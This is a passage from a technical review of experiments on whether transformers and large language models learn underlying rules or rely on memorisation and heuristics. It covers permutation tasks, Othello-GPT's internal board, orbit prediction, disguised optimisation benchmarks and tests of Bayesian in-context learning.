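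*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory on why this connection is hard to learn. It studies chains that alternate between permutations given in the prompt and permutations stored in the weights. It proves that, for a broad class of learning methods that resembles gradient descent, either the amount of data or the computing time must grow exponentially with the chain's length. If the training data also includes shorter chains, a transformer can learn the task efficiently.

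The 18.6% task is a chain of this type, since it uses the header, then the stored addition, then the header again. It is too short for the theorem to predict failure, but the proposed remedy would be easy to test by training a single network to translate tokens first and introducing the shift later. The researchers instead trained separate networks on the two tasks.

### Affine rules and polynomials

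An affine rule has the form f(x) = ax + b mod 17, with a from 1 to 16 and b from 0 to 16, which gives 272 rules. Two pairs are enough to identify a rule. If 2 goes to 11 and 5 goes to 3, the output changes by −8, or 9 mod 17, while the input changes by 3. So a is 9/3 = 3, and b is 11 − 6 = 5. Distinguishing an affine rule from an arbitrary permutation takes at least three pairs.

With fixed symbols, the small transformer's error was 1.11 bits, and a network with 25 million weights did no better, at 1.12. A predictor that only ruled out symbols already used would have an error of 1.12 or 1.20 bits, depending again on whether the last answer is counted. Polynomials of degree 2 to 5 gave errors between 1.05 and 1.42 bits.

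The symbols kept their meanings, so unstable meanings cannot be the reason. The researchers therefore propose a second limit, on the depth of the calculation. Finding the shift in a rotation takes one subtraction, but finding a in an affine rule takes a division mod 17.

The lookup account doesn't predict complete failure either. A table of answers for every combination of two pairs and a new input would have 1.1 million entries and take about 4.5 million bits, less than half of the small network's measured capacity. However, the corresponding table for rotations, with one pair and a new input, has only 3,840 entries. Each affine entry would come up much less often in training, which is a reason to expect slow learning if the network relies on lookup. The affine result is therefore slightly easier to explain by lookup than by arithmetic, but it is weak evidence because the researchers didn't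 give the network the help that it had with rotations.

For rotations, they began with 95% of the sequences following the pattern and lowered the share to 50% over 30,000 steps. Without this aid, the network only ruled out used symbols for 80,000 steps before it suddenly improved, much as in grokking. The affine networks were trained without the aid and for no more than 150,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether such rules are unlearnable or just can't be learned with the training methods they tried.

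Other work suggests that the training was the problem. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form ax + by mod 29, which also have two unknown coefficients. After training on at least 256 of the 841 possible rules, a six-layer network could solve rules that were not in its training set. It could combine earlier examples to answer a new question. For instance, if (1, 2) gives 7 and (3, 1) gives 11, then (4, 3) must give 18, whatever the coefficients are.

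He and colleagues chose training rules in groups of four that shared coefficients, gave every rule an equal place in each batch and used the same inputs for all of them. They could not get the network to learn without these batches. Qchohi and Rossi prepared their training the same way in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), and their networks also solved unseen rules only after training on at least 256 rules. Neither experiment included arbitrary permutations, though. In the follow-up, ruling out symbols already used may have been an easy partial solution where training got stuck.

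Transformers can learn affine rules on ordinary tokens in another setting too. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) used sequences in which each number is a times the previous one plus c, mod m. A single-layer transformer learnt to predict such sequences for m = 2,048, even with values of a and c it had not seen. But it relied on a regularity that random inputs don't have. The last binary digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits repeat every four, and so on, so the network could copy much of the answer from earlier in the sequence. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that larger moduli required a curriculum, which is training that starts with easier cases.

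### Two separate controls

The 16! permutations in the rotation test do nothing to prevent lookup. As in the 20-symbol test, a network can handle them by ruling out symbols already used, so the only rules it might store are the 16 rotations, which are few enough to memorise.

Opaque symbols and a large hypothesis space protect against memorisation in different ways, and neither can replace the other. Reassigning the labels in the 20-symbol test would have changed nothing, since a random permutation with its symbols renamed is still a random permutation. A memorised table of the sets of used outputs would still work, and only its size makes it an unlikely explanation. For rotations, the table is tiny, so only the relabelling makes it unlikely.

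*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) applied the same idea to ordinary text. Its models represent each token by a random list of numbers that changes from one sequence to the next. Given a long enough context, they predicted text about as well as a standard model. They couldn't have stored anything about the tokens themselves, so they must have inferred from the surrounding text how each one was being used.

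Failure with opaque symbols is harder to interpret than success, because relabelling takes away useful knowledge along with any memorised table. A person who can add may still struggle if the digits change meaning on every page. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) notes that networks trained on a fixed vocabulary tend to rely on particular symbols and have trouble when variables are renamed. The failure on opaque rotations is therefore to be expected both from a network that had memorised 256 answers and from one that could add but had never learnt to translate the symbols.

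## Othello games and planetary orbits

A network can store the whole table of rotations, so success on that task does not rule out lookup. Two better-known experiments avoid this problem by training transformers on Othello games and planetary orbits. Both tasks have an enormous number of possible sequences and an exact answer at every step, and the networks predict very well. Researchers still disagree about what the networks learnt.

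### Othello from lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so whether a move is legal can depend on the whole game so far.

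In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only the list of squares played, with a separate symbol for each square and no rules, colours or picture of the board. On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

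The network cannot have stored all possible games. The usual estimate is about 10⁵⁸, and the first 11 moves alone can go in 212 million ways, over ten times the number of training games. At about 190 bits per game and the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could hold roughly half a million games, a fortieth of its training set. It could not have stored the legal moves for every board either, since there are about 10²⁸ boards. (These counts are not in the paper.)

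Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if just a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the errors were in those games, the error rate on them would be 0.08%. The network had never seen a sequence that began with C5, though it may have seen some of the test boards, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

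Since the network is not recalling games, it might be tracking the board and applying the rules of Othello, or it might be using many heuristics that happen to work in random games. Either method would produce legal moves on this test, so researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading and changing the board

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% on an untrained network, so it was not simply computing the board from the list of moves. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, misclassified at least 20%.

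To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. This is strong evidence against the network using a table of past games, because such a table would have no entry for an impossible board.

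Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, and a linear probe cannot make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum of the network's activity. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity, which left 0.10 errors per case.

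Later tests support the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learnt similar features of the board. A probe can get part of the board right without any information about flips, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Against this baseline, the evidence for an internal board is strongest for the "mine" and "yours" encoding.

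The internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the network had worked out all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal and a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it probably uses several methods at once.

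### Many local rules

A programmer would update the board one move at a time, flipping discs according to a single rule. In 2024 another group studied how Othello-GPT works out the board state and concluded that it most likely uses a "bag of heuristics", although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

One rule they traced is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably yours". The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 was already "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. Probes at successive layers showed the same kind of revision on squares throughout the board, with the estimate for a square rising and falling before it settled.

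They also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move to G1, for example, is legal if F1 is "yours" and E1 is "mine", or if F1 and E1 are "yours" and D1 is "mine". There are 1,036 such patterns on the whole board, 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the middle and later layers, neurons that each served a single square detected 75% of the patterns almost without error. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that other parts of the network do much of the same work. Switching them off in the last layer raised the probability by 15 points, so those neurons normally lower it. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can play in a corner at the start.

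"Heuristic" seems the right word for the rule about A4, which gives wrong answers that other rules have to correct. The word fits the patterns less well, because a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. Checking all 1,036 patterns at once therefore applies the full rule, written out square by square. An ordinary program that checks legal moves with a loop also makes many local checks, one after another, while a transformer has to make them in parallel.

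A transformer's architecture also limits how it can update the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that applying the flips in order would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and this network has eight. A layer also can't use the finished board from the previous move, because the network completes that board only in a later layer. Many approximate rules that correct each other may be close to the best method available. Together, these rules can still form a working model of the board, much as the heuristics for small sums did for arithmetic.

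Othello-GPT's method for predicting legal moves is inexact. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which would be zero under an exact procedure, rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the top prediction is legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% after a player has had to pass, which the list of moves does not show.

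### Detours

Looking inside a network is laborious, and changing the conditions can be just as informative. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions, such as "north, east, east", for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But the street map that best fitted the routes a network produced contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so the network's errors were not random slips. A legal next turn is weak evidence of a map because very different places often allow the same turns.

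Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same directions from there on. In a separate test, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, as if a road were closed. They also ran both tests on Othello models, including a version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games.

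| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Valid with no steps replaced | Valid with 10% of steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi: random routes | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Othello: random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The two Othello networks have the same design, but one was trained on championship games and the other on random moves. Both look competent on ordinary games, yet only the one trained on random moves still works when play becomes unusual. Expert players choose from a narrow range of moves, so a network trained on their games can learn and keep rules that depend on their habits, whereas such rules soon fail in random games. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, and the comparison does not separate the effect of having fewer games from that of a narrower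 range of moves.

Othello-GPT therefore passes a demanding behavioural test, apparently by using a collection of local rules. Whether a network that relies on heuristics will fail under new conditions depends on how much the heuristics cover, so finding them inside the network does not show that it will fail.

### Planets and the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a transformer that can predict orbits has also learnt the force.

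The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and with random masses, orbit sizes and orbit shapes. The only force on each planet was its star's gravity. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, gave each interval its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, either a week or six months later. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a predictor that repeats the last position, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

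By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, to output the force on the planets of our own solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

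Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not mention distance at all. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible with the right information.

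The failure to recover Newton's law is clear, but Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five samples are random selections from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. When a search finds a different formula for each selection, the most likely explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions, not that the network contains five laws.

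They also gave three commercial language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. Newton's law was surely in the training text of all three models, so a model's failure to apply a law to unlabelled numbers is weak evidence that it does not contain that law.

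### Measuring inductive bias

The force test checks for one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also propose a general measure based on a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

Suppose someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of labelled sequences and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that thinks in terms of positions should give the two sequences the same label every time, while its labels for different positions should be unrelated. The two scores are

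R-IB = how often the answers agree when the states are the same

D-IB = how often the answers differ when the states are different

both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always answered 1 would do perfectly on R-IB and get nothing on D-IB. For orbits, where the state is a list of continuous quantities, they used a graded version and found that the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

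A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not helped by this measure. The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards with the same legal moves. In a related test, when another kind of network reconstructed a board wrongly, the result often had exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that such networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move.

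However, the measure penalises networks that generalise sensibly. All the test boards came from openings that lead to the same position after ten moves, so many of them look alike. A network that carries a label over from one board to a similar one scores lower, even if it represents both boards correctly. Training on the game helped a great deal on questions that depend on the board in a more natural way. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one with random starting weights.

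### Did the test damage what it was looking for?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* relies on fine-tuning, which changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can destroy the knowledge being tested. In its experiments, fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples erased a network's representations of speed and distance but not of mass. Without a representation of distance, a network cannot express an inverse-square law. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and read the force from the network's existing activity, they recovered the physical signal.

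The objection weakens the evidence that the orbit network lacked the relevant quantities, but it does not show that the network used them. As Vafa and colleagues note, a probe may be able to read many different descriptions of the world from the same activity, without showing which of them the network relies on. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of video-generating models, similarly argues that a wrong video does not necessarily mean the model lacks the physical law.

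### An ellipse or a force

Another reply is that the task never required the force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first found a fault in the original design. Every coordinate interval had its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this poorly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The force law depends on distance, so a network that cannot measure distance accurately will not learn it.

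They then trained small transformers on single planets, using the coordinates as plain numbers and adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learnt to tolerate small errors. What the networks learnt depended on how many past positions they could see.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

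A network given a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network given only two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse, calculates the gravitational force instead. The networks with the longer record also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy does not favour Newton's method.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Velocity is the change in position, and force shows up as the change in velocity, so along each coordinate the force is roughly proportional to

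x(next) − 2x(now) + x(before)

On a circular orbit of radius 1, for example, the values 0.98, 1 and 0.98 give −0.04. Dividing by the square of the time step, 0.04, gives −1, the correct force in the experiment's units. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that holds two positions and a good prediction of the next, even if the network did not work out the force first. Li and colleagues had altered the Othello board represented inside their network to see whether its predictions changed, but Liu and colleagues did not run this test on the force.

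Liu and colleagues also describe fitting ellipses as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". By the definitions used here, fitting ellipses is inference, because the network estimates the shape of an orbit it has never seen from the positions it is given. It is also a heuristic for mechanics, because it works only while the planet stays on one ellipse. Their experiment shows what a transformer can learn under favourable conditions, whereas Vafa, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, describes the original question as whether models have so far made the leap from prediction to understanding.

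A collision would show which of the two methods a network uses. If something struck the planet halfway through the record, the planet would continue on a new ellipse. A network that calculated the force would predict correctly again after seeing two positions on the new path, while one that fitted an ellipse to the whole record would combine positions from both orbits. The training data contains only undisturbed orbits, on which both methods give the same predictions, so testing on more solar systems of this kind would not distinguish them.

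## Large language models on tasks with a calculable answer

The networks in the permutation, Othello and orbit experiments each learnt one task from data made for that task. A language model is trained on a large part of the web before it is tested, which makes its output harder to compare with an exact answer. The model may reproduce a solution to the task from its training data, and its prior probabilities for the possible answers may differ from those the tester assumes.

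### Test functions in disguise

Researchers compare optimisation methods on standard mathematical functions whose highest points are known. These functions appear in many textbooks and code libraries, so a language model may have memorised where those points are. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on five of them. The model proposed a point with two to six coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and received the function's value there before choosing the next point. It could receive up to 120 values. The score was the gap between the function's highest value and the highest one the model found, averaged over five runs.

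The researchers also made disguised versions by shuffling the coordinates, reversing some at random and raising each to a random power between 0.5 and 2, which stretches part of the range and squeezes the rest. They then rescaled and shifted the output. The table gives the gaps for Opus 5 when it proposed one point at a time. The last column is for a classical method, which fits a statistical model to the values so far and tries the point with the largest expected improvement.

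| Function | Coordinates | Opus 5, standard | Opus 5, disguised | Classical method, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.000001 | 0.0012 |
| Hartmann-3 | 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 0.000002 | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| Ackley | 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Rastrigin | 5 | 0 | 8.4 | 20.3 |

In their written reasoning, the models often named the function they were working on. On the standard versions, the gap tended to shrink by several orders of magnitude around the point where they named it. On the disguised versions it shrank more slowly, although the models still recognised some functions by their shape. Branin, for example, has three equally good optima, and recalling this helped a little.

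The classical method did about as well on both versions, so the disguise had not made the problems harder for every method. But the drop for Opus 5 does not measure recall alone. The highest points of the standard Ackley and Rastrigin functions lie at the centre of the search space, which a model might try without recognising the function. The disguise moves each coordinate of that point to a value between 0.25 and 0.71. Rastrigin's many peaks are also evenly spaced, which a model could work out from the values, but the random powers make the spacing uneven.

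Opus 5 still beat the classical method on all five disguised functions, which is good evidence that it can optimise without relying on a remembered answer. The evidence for the older models is much weaker. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both found the exact peak of the standard Ackley function, but on the disguised version their average gaps were 4.8 and 6.4, no better than the classical method's 3.5.

Hu and colleagues found the models even more useful for designing molecules, where Opus 5 matched or beat many specialised methods on a small budget. Some of those tasks reward similarity to a known drug, such as albuterol, and the study did not include a disguised version, so the results do not show how much the models recalled.

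### When new material is also larger

Comparing familiar and new material is informative only if the two are otherwise alike. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would recover the network of causes behind a data set. Nine data sets were well known and four were newly generated. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times on each data set, then checked whether a model's predicted range contained the true average score.

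It did so in 17.7% of cases for the well-known data sets and 11.7% for the new ones. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised results. However, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight, did better on the new data sets (47%) than on the old ones (36%). They argue that it was still recalling results, because it did worse on the new data for one much-studied algorithm. But that drop, from 47% (17 of 36 ranges correct) to 31% (5 of 16), could easily be chance.

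They also found that the models disagreed more about the new data sets than the old ones. The size of the networks is a simpler explanation for this than all the models having memorised the same published results for the old data sets. One of the scores counts wrong connections, so it grows with the network, and several of the well-known networks are very small. On Hepar2, the largest well-known network, the average disagreement was 59, compared with 43 and 68 on new networks with 50 and 60 variables.

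### Involutions in commercial models

Dalal, Misra and Parekh, who trained small transformers to tell involutions from arbitrary permutations, also gave the task to commercial models in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026). They told each model that f was a bijection (a permutation) on the numbers from 0 to 15, listed some pairs, such as f(3) = 9 and f(7) = 2, and asked for f(9). If f is an involution, the answer is 3.

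| Model | Error in the probability of an involution | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |

All five commercial models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current ones. The roughly fiftyfold gap between them and the small transformer also makes them look much worse than they are, because the prompt never mentioned involutions. The "exact" answer assumes that half of all sequences come from an involution. The small transformer had learnt this from its training data, but the commercial models had no way to learn it.

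A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much this matters. With the two pairs above and an even chance of an involution, the probability that f(9) is 3 is 0.58, and the entropy of the prediction is 2.52 bits. Under a literal reading of the prompt, a model would treat every permutation as equally likely and give each of the 14 unused numbers a probability of 1/14, with an entropy of 3.81 bits. That answer is correct for the question as asked, but it would count as an error of 1.29 bits, more than any average in the table.

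Where the evidence for an involution was strong, GPT-4o gave the swapped answer a probability of 98.7%. Under the literal reading of the prompt, the swapped answer would never be more likely than any other unused number, however many swaps had already appeared, so GPT-4o was evidently not using that reading. It picks up the pattern, and its prior favours patterns of this kind, but the test cannot show whether it favours them too strongly or too weakly.

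The measurements were also rough. OpenAI's models gave only their five highest probabilities, and Dalal and colleagues spread the remainder evenly. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 answers per question and counted them. If a model divides its probability evenly between 14 numbers, 20 draws will usually miss some of them, so the estimated entropy averages about 3.26 bits instead of 3.81. Sampling alone therefore causes an error of 0.55 bits, which is as large as Claude's whole score.

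Claude also had the lowest entropy error and the highest error in the probability of an involution. Its error of 0.50 on the second measure is about what a model would get if it ignored the evidence and gave the same answer every time. As in the tests on 20 symbols, a model's beliefs can be wrong even when its level of uncertainty is correct.

The researchers also asked three of the models to think step by step. GPT-4o got 9.0% of the answers right, Gemini 7.5% and Claude 6.0%. Guessing among the unused numbers would be right about 8% of the time. GPT-4o's most probable immediate answer was right 21.4% of the time. In its written steps, GPT-4o correctly noted that outputs could not repeat but missed the swaps.

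The paper does not give the best achievable score, and without that comparison 21.4% sounds poor. If the questions followed the order used in training, with one check for a swap after every two new inputs, most outputs would be nearly impossible to predict. By a rough count, an ideal predictor would get only about 21% right. On that assumption, GPT-4o's immediate answers were about as good as possible, and it lost that advantage when asked to reason. However, the result comes from a single prompt wording and is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

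### Supplying the prior

A test can avoid the argument about priors by stating them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) gave models the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the evidence, and asked for the posterior. It used a version of Twenty Questions and an environment called ProteinWorld. Models that answered without written reasoning did not update accurately in either, across model families and release years. They could not reliably calculate even simple posteriors.

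These failures are harder to excuse than the ones on involutions, because the prompt contained all the necessary information. However, they occurred when models answered immediately. When models reasoned in writing, they typically kept checking a correct posterior for thousands of unnecessary tokens, so at least some of them can reach the right answer.

Training may also help. *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn probabilistic reasoning by imitating a Bayesian reasoner. Imitation on one task could teach a model either the general way of updating or just good answers for that task. Telling these apart requires tests on tasks with different hypotheses and evidence.

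### Coin flips that the model makes up

Another approach is to ask whether a model's predictions are consistent with any prior at all. Suppose that a coin of unknown bias has landed heads on three flips out of four. A predictor that began with every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3 for the fifth flip. Now let the predictor make up the fifth flip, using its own probabilities, and ask it about the sixth. If the made-up flip is heads, its probability for heads rises to 5/7. If it is tails, the probability falls to 4/7. The average is

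2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

which is the same as before. The predictor has not observed anything new about the coin, so on average its prediction should stay where it was. This is called the martingale property, and a Bayesian predictor has it whatever its prior, provided that the order of the flips carries no information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to models that are now old, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 50 flips of coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, had them continue the sequences many times and compared the results with those of a Bayesian predictor. Most models passed over continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5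 clearly failed the main test.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They give less weight to the long continuations, because even a model that rarely makes errors will eventually make one. If the chance of an error is 1% at each flip, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100.

Passing the test proves little, because a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes without learning anything from the flips. A model that keeps a running average weighted towards recent flips also passes. If its current probability for heads is 0.6 and each new flip moves it a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0, it goes to 0.64 after heads and 0.54 after tails. Its expected probability after the next flip is therefore 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, the same as its current one. Yet its predictions depend on the order of the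 flips, and a Bayesian predictor's would not if the order carried no information.

Partly for this reason, Falck and colleagues also measured whether the models' uncertainty fell at the Bayesian rate as the number of flips grew. It fell at fairly close to that rate in GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, but too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

### What the order of examples costs

A July 2025 reply, *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, attributed the failures to position encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position in the text. They make the same flips in a different order a different input. It derived that the resulting violations should shrink roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of examples.

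In a revised version of *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. Suppose the right probability is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.4 for another. The average of the two is exactly right, and the expected loss of either prediction alone is only 0.029 bits above the best possible. In general, the average extra loss over all orders equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a non-negative loss from using a single order.

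After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. Before scoring, the researchers mixed a 1% share of an even split into the models' probabilities to avoid very large penalties. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, the variation between orders in Qwen2.5-7B fell to about a twentieth of its former size. Its predictions also became slightly worse, so the position signals had been helping them.

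Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers without position signals, and order had no effect on their output. The design guaranteed this result, because the networks pooled all positions in a way that cannot register order. The result does not show that position signals are the only cause of order effects in a language model. In a language model, each token's calculation can use only the tokens before it, so order can matter even without position signals.

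Much of the dispute is about what a model will be used for. If it only has to predict the next real observation, an extra loss of 0.02 bits hardly matters. Falck and colleagues had in mind a drug company that stops a trial halfway and uses a model to fill in the missing patients. The model then predicts from its own earlier output, so small errors can build up over many patients, and scores on real observations do not measure this build-up.

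A small loss after 256 flips is also weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule, because by then using the share of heads so far gives nearly the same answer. The two methods differ more at the start. After three heads in a row, the share of heads gives tails a probability of zero, whereas a Bayesian predictor still gives it some probability. After four flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian ones. That is better evidence, although it does not distinguish Bayes' rule from adding one to each count, which is itself Bayes' rule with a particular prior.

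### From correlation to use

To see how a model arrives at such predictions, Chlon and colleagues looked for the number of flips and the number of heads in its internal activity. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then took the part of Qwen's activity that carried the counts on one prompt and copied it into its activity on a second prompt with different counts. This moved the second prompt's output 88% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

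So the model uses a running count. It cannot be recalling whole sequences, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences of 256 flips. But in sequences up to that length, only about 33,000 combinations of the number of heads and the number of flips can arise, and the model could have memorised the probability of heads for many of them. As with the permutations, the sufficient statistic reduces a huge number of possible inputs to a manageable number of cases.

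In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked in large language models for an internal scale of uncertainty like the one they had found in their small transformers. The prompts contained up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They calculated the exact uncertainty that the labels should leave. For each model, they then found the direction along which last-layer activity varied most and compared positions along it with the calculated uncertainty.

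| Model | Correlation with exact uncertainty | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | about 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-410M | about 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.65 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Four of the five models show a clear relationship. Agarwal and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's failure to its compressed form of attention, but only one model in the comparison uses this form, so other differences could be responsible.

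The exact uncertainty falls as the number of examples rises, so anything inside a model that tracks prompt length would also correlate with it. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among the words, and the movement along the scale largely disappeared. They argue that shuffling removes the evidence. But in their formula the exact answer depends only on how many labels are "positive" and how many are "negative", and shuffling changes neither number, so the movement should have remained. Its disappearance is evidence against a simple measure of length, but it also suggests that the scale tracks something other than the calculated posterior, perhaps how well the labels fit the words.

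The researchers also tested whether the scale matters to the model's predictions. When they removed that direction from Pythia-410M's activity, they could no longer read the uncertainty from it, but the predictions did not worsen in proportion. They conclude that the direction reflects uncertainty, but that the calculation does not have to pass through it. The coin-flip experiment is better evidence of how a model predicts, because copying the counts changed the output.

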